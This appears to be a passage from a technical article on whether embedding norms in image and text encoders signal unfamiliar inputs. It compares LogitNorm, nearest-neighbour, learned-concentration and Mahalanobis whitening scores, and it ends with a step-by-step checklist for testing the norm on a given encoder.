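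The same paper reports that LogitNorm concentrates the embeddings in a few directions, and argues that it also encourages them to collapse towards the origin. It treats this collapse as a defect, although a norm-based detector benefits if unfamiliar embeddings collapse more than familiar ones. Its argument for the collapse is incomplete, because the loss doesn't change with the scale of the logits, so minimising it doesn't directly shrink them.

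Its alternative, ELogitNorm, replaces τ||f|| with the average distance from the embedding to the boundaries between the predicted class and each other class. In the cat-and-dog example, this distance is zero for the embedding (7, 7). If the classifier has no biases, making an embedding ten times longer multiplies both the logits and the distance by ten, so the loss stays the same. ELogitNorm therefore constrains the norm no more than LogitNorm does, but it rewards a different arrangement of embedding directions.

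The paper compared the methods in a ResNet-50 with ImageNet as the familiar set, using the largest softmax probability as the score. On three datasets clearly different from ImageNet, the average AUROC was 0.852 with ordinary training, 0.915 with LogitNorm and 0.932 with ELogitNorm. On two datasets that resemble ImageNet more closely, the averages were 0.760, 0.746 and 0.769 respectively. Because the score was a class probability, these results don't show how well the norm itself would have separated familiar from unfamiliar images.

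### Nearest neighbours on the sphere

If only directions are available, the user can measure how far a new image's direction is from those of familiar images. One version averages the cosine distance to the 20 nearest familiar images. This requires storing familiar embeddings and searching them for every new image, while the norm requires neither.

This score depends on the chosen familiar set, so it avoids the reversal that affects the norm, but it isn't always the better detector. With COCO as the familiar set for CLIP, Ahnouch and Elaachak measured an AUROC of 0.688 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.841 for the norm, treating a small norm as the sign of unfamiliarity. Normalising would have discarded the better of these two signals. With DINOv2, the nearest-neighbour score was far better than the norm for both familiar sets.

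### Learning a separate measure of certainty

A network can also predict its certainty as a separate output instead of using the norm. This output is usually the concentration κ of a von Mises–Fisher distribution. MCInfoNCE, introduced in 2023, predicts such a distribution for each image, draws random points from it and applies InfoNCE to those points. A high κ keeps the points close together, which lowers the loss if the predicted direction is right and raises it if the direction is wrong.

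Li, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning with Explicit Concentration on the Hypersphere*, avoid the random sampling. They add two terms to the SimCLR loss for each pair of altered copies:

−0.05 (κ₁ + κ₂) cos θ + 0.005 (κ₁² + κ₂²),

where θ is the angle between the copies' directions. The first term rewards a high κ when the copies agree, and the second stops κ from growing without limit. For a fixed angle with a positive cosine, the sum is smallest when each κ equals 5 cos θ. If an image's copies usually have a cosine of 0.9, the best κ is about 4.5, and if they have a cosine of 0.3, it is about 1.5. In effect, the network learns to predict how well an image's altered copies will agree. These values can rank images, but like raw norms they can't be read as literal concentrations.

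To test κ, the team applied 18 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, to CIFAR-10 images at increasing severity. The rank correlation between severity and κ averaged −0.88, so κ fell as the images got worse. MCInfoNCE did about as well on many corruptions but failed on some kinds of blur. For zoom blur its correlation was +0.60, against −0.94 for the new method. Each correlation covers only a few severity levels, so these figures don't show how well κ ranks individual images.

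Adding Gaussian noise to the training augmentations changed the correlation for that kind of noise from negative to positive. This fits the formula, because a network that has learned to give noisy copies the same direction should not predict disagreement for a noisy image.

κ was inconsistent at detecting unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 0.82 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, but 0.63 with the sets swapped. A nearest-neighbour classifier on ResNet-18 features reached 0.966 and 0.865, and adding κ to those features raised the figures slightly, to 0.968 and 0.879. The baselines didn't include the raw norm of the direction vector, which the network already computes before normalising it, so it isn't clear that learning κ is worth the extra training.

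### Whitening the embeddings

Some distances allow for the fact that familiar embeddings vary far more in some directions than in others. Whitening makes this variation equal. It subtracts the mean embedding μ and rescales the result with the covariance matrix Σ of the familiar embeddings:

w = Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ).

The squared length of the whitened embedding w is its Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean. A large whitened norm indicates an unfamiliar image, whereas a small raw norm is the usual sign of one.

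Suppose the embeddings of familiar images have four independent coordinates with standard deviations of 10, 1, 1 and 1. After subtracting the mean, a familiar image's embedding is (15, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and an unfamiliar one's is (2, 3, 3, 3), with lengths of 15.0 and 5.6. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 3, 3, 3), with lengths of 1.7 and 5.2. The unfamiliar image now has the longer embedding because it deviates in directions where familiar images hardly vary.

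Ahnouch and Elaachak show that the same thing happens in real encoders. In one CLIP model, the 95 leading directions out of 768 account for 66% of the embeddings' squared distance from the mean. Whitening makes every direction count equally on average, so the share of those 95 falls to 12% (95/768). The whitened norm therefore depends mostly on directions in which the original embeddings vary little.

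The whitened norm is also more consistent between encoders than the raw norm. The average correlation between two encoders' rankings of the same photographs was 0.62 for the whitened norm and 0.18 for the raw one. Photographs with large whitened norms tended to have distant nearest neighbours, with an average correlation of 0.80, so the whitened norm behaves like an estimate of how unusual a photograph is among the familiar ones.

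The AUROCs below are from the comparison in which the raw norm reversed for CLIP. The middle row shows Mahalanobis++, which scales embeddings to length one before whitening them.

| Score | CLIP, COCO familiar | CLIP, CIFAR-100 familiar | DINOv2, COCO familiar | DINOv2, CIFAR-100 familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitened norm | 0.895 | 0.947 | 0.974 | 0.907 |
| Whitened norm after normalising | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.973 | 0.954 |
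| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.688 | 0.895 | 0.957 | 0.939 |

The whitened norm beat nearest-neighbour distance in three of the four settings. It needs only a mean and a covariance matrix at test time, but estimating them requires a fairly large sample of familiar images.

### Why Gaussian thresholds fail

The individual coordinates of a whitened embedding look close to Gaussian, and some researchers have concluded that the whole embedding is Gaussian. If it were, a formula would give the threshold for the whitened norm. With 768 coordinates, the norm would have a mean of 27.7 and a standard deviation of 0.71, and only 1% of familiar images would exceed about 29.4.

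For COCO images in CLIP, Ahnouch and Elaachak measured a similar average, 27.4, but a standard deviation of 3.9. The supposed 1% threshold is therefore only half a standard deviation above the average, and 31% of the familiar images exceed it. Whitening a sample with its own covariance makes the mean squared norm equal the number of coordinates, whatever the distribution, so the agreement between the averages is no evidence for the Gaussian model.

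Each coordinate is close to normally distributed on its own, but the coordinates' sizes rise and fall together. Each image has something like its own multiplier, which scales its deviations in all the little-used directions. If the coordinates varied independently, large and small ones would mostly balance out in the norm, but a shared multiplier makes them all larger or smaller together. Making all 768 coordinates 20% larger adds 5.5 to an average norm, nearly eight times the standard deviation that the Gaussian model predicts.

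The remedy is to set the threshold from the measured norms of familiar images. When Ahnouch and Elaachak recalibrated the score this way, a nominal 1% threshold flagged 1.0% of images. The AUROC doesn't change, because recalibration leaves the ranking almost unchanged.

### When normalising helps

Among the settings above, normalising before whitening raised the AUROC from 0.907 to 0.954 for DINOv2 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, but lowered it from 0.895 to 0.853 for CLIP with COCO.

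Ahnouch and Elaachak suggest that normalising helps when familiar and unfamiliar images have different norms, because these "corrupt the covariance fit", and slightly hurts when they don't. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their method and results. They estimate the covariance from familiar images alone, so the norms of unfamiliar images can't affect it. The raw norm also separated familiar from unfamiliar images well in the CLIP setting, where normalising hurt, and was no better than chance on average in the DINOv2 setting, where normalising helped.

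A simpler explanation that fits all four settings is that normalising hurt more when the raw norm was more informative, in either direction. It hurt most for CLIP with COCO, hurt very little in the two intermediate settings, and helped for DINOv2 with CIFAR-100. Normalising may remove a useful signal in the first case and mostly noise in the last. Four settings are too few to confirm this, and an average AUROC near 0.5 can arise when norms differ in opposite directions across datasets and the differences cancel out.

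The Mahalanobis distance still works after normalisation because most of its signal doesn't depend on length. If an image's embedding has unusually large deviations in the little-used directions, it points in a different direction from a typical embedding, and normalisation doesn't change that direction. On familiar test images, scores with and without normalisation correlated at 0.99.

Normalisation can also be partial. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide each embedding by a power of its norm:

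φ(z) = z / ||z||^β.

The new norm is ||z||^(1−β). For the two photographs with norms of 20 and 5, different values of β give the following:

| β | New norm of the first | New norm of the second |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 89.4 | 11.2 |
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

Only β = 1 discards the norm. Any other value keeps the information but changes its influence on the distance, and values above 1 reverse the order.

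The team tested this on twelve vision transformers, with ImageNet as the familiar set and five unfamiliar datasets. They measured the share of unfamiliar images that a detector misses when it flags 5% of the familiar ones. On average, the plain Mahalanobis distance missed 37.2%, the fully normalised version 36.0% and nearest-neighbour distance 40.1%. Full normalisation lowered the share in ten of the models, with the largest drop in a CLIP model, from 33.5% to 27.8%. It raised the share in two ViTs pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, from 35.7% to 38.7% in one and from 25.3% to 28.2% in the other.

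The best β varied widely between models and unfamiliar datasets, and was sometimes negative. Janiak and colleagues choose it from the familiar embeddings alone, based on how many directions they vary in locally and how quickly the variation within each class falls off from one direction to the next. Their choice lowered the average to 35.3% and beat both fixed versions in seven of the twelve models. The gain over full normalisation was modest, but the method avoided almost all of the damage in the two ViTs.

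### Norms trained to represent relevance

In text search, training can use the norm to help rank documents. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, test what happens when only one side of the comparison is normalised. If q is the embedding of a query, d that of a document and θ the angle between them, normalising only the query gives the score

||d|| cos θ.

With dot-product scoring and a query of norm 1, a document with a norm of 10 and a cosine of 0.7 scores 7, so it ranks above one with a norm of 5 and a cosine of 0.9, which scores 4.5. Normalising only the document makes the score ||q|| cos θ. The query's norm multiplies every document's score by the same number, so it can't change the ranking, but it acts like a temperature during training.

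Feng and Watanabe trained a text encoder called Contriever on web search data, then tested it on other collections with a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 100. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning, the model scored 7.4 when trained with cosine similarity and 12.7 when trained with only the query normalised. On the broader BEIR collection, the scores were 41.0 and 44.0. To check whether the document norms caused the improvement, they tested the query-normalised model with and without those norms. Using the norms raised its score from 27.3 to 33.4.

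The benefit depended on the encoders' initial weights and on the task. When those weights were random, plain cosine training beat this method on all four groups of benchmarks. Cosine training also did better on tasks that treat the two inputs alike, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

A document's norm is the same for every query, so it can only represent something like general usefulness, which need not match familiarity. Cookie notices are very common on the web but answer almost no one's question, so relevance training should give them short embeddings. A rare technical page that answers many questions could have a long one. A small norm in an encoder trained for relevance might therefore indicate that a document is useless rather than unfamiliar.

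*PACE* found that when models that embed both text and images were trained directly with dot products, matching pairs with larger norms tended to have lower cosines (correlation −0.78). The larger norms seem to have compensated for poor agreement in direction, so reading a large norm as certainty would have been misleading for those pairs.

The paper's proposed method trains with cosine similarity first and switches to dot products later, which weakened this correlation to −0.11. Across 36 datasets, the smaller of its two models ranked the right answer first for 59.0% of queries on average. Keeping cosine similarity in the second stage lowered the average to 57.2%, so the norms helped with ranking. Neither PACE nor Feng and Watanabe tested whether these norms detect unfamiliar inputs.

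### Checking the norm on a particular encoder

The norm is cheap to compute, but its meaning depends on the training and the layer. A user can check it with a few hundred images:

1. Take the vector before any normalisation and compute the norms. If they are all 1, look for an earlier output. If they vary by only a few per cent, check whether the network ends in a LayerNorm, and try the layer before it.

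2. Collect familiar images that the encoder didn't train on, and several kinds of unfamiliar image that could realistically turn up. For an X-ray archive, these might be holiday photos, scanned letters and scans from another type of machine.

3. Compute a separate AUROC for each unfamiliar kind, treating a small norm as the sign of unfamiliarity. A value clearly below 0.5 means that the pattern is reversed. With 200 images in each group, an AUROC near 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.025.

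4. Blur, crop or shrink some familiar images and measure them again. If their norms fall as far as those of the unfamiliar images, a small norm can't tell a bad picture from a new subject.

5. Compute the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores on the same images. Keep the norm only if it catches unfamiliar images that these scores miss, or if they are too expensive to run.

6. Set the threshold from the familiar images' measured norms, then test it on images that played no part in choosing it. Repeat the whole check whenever the encoder or the way of preparing the images changes.
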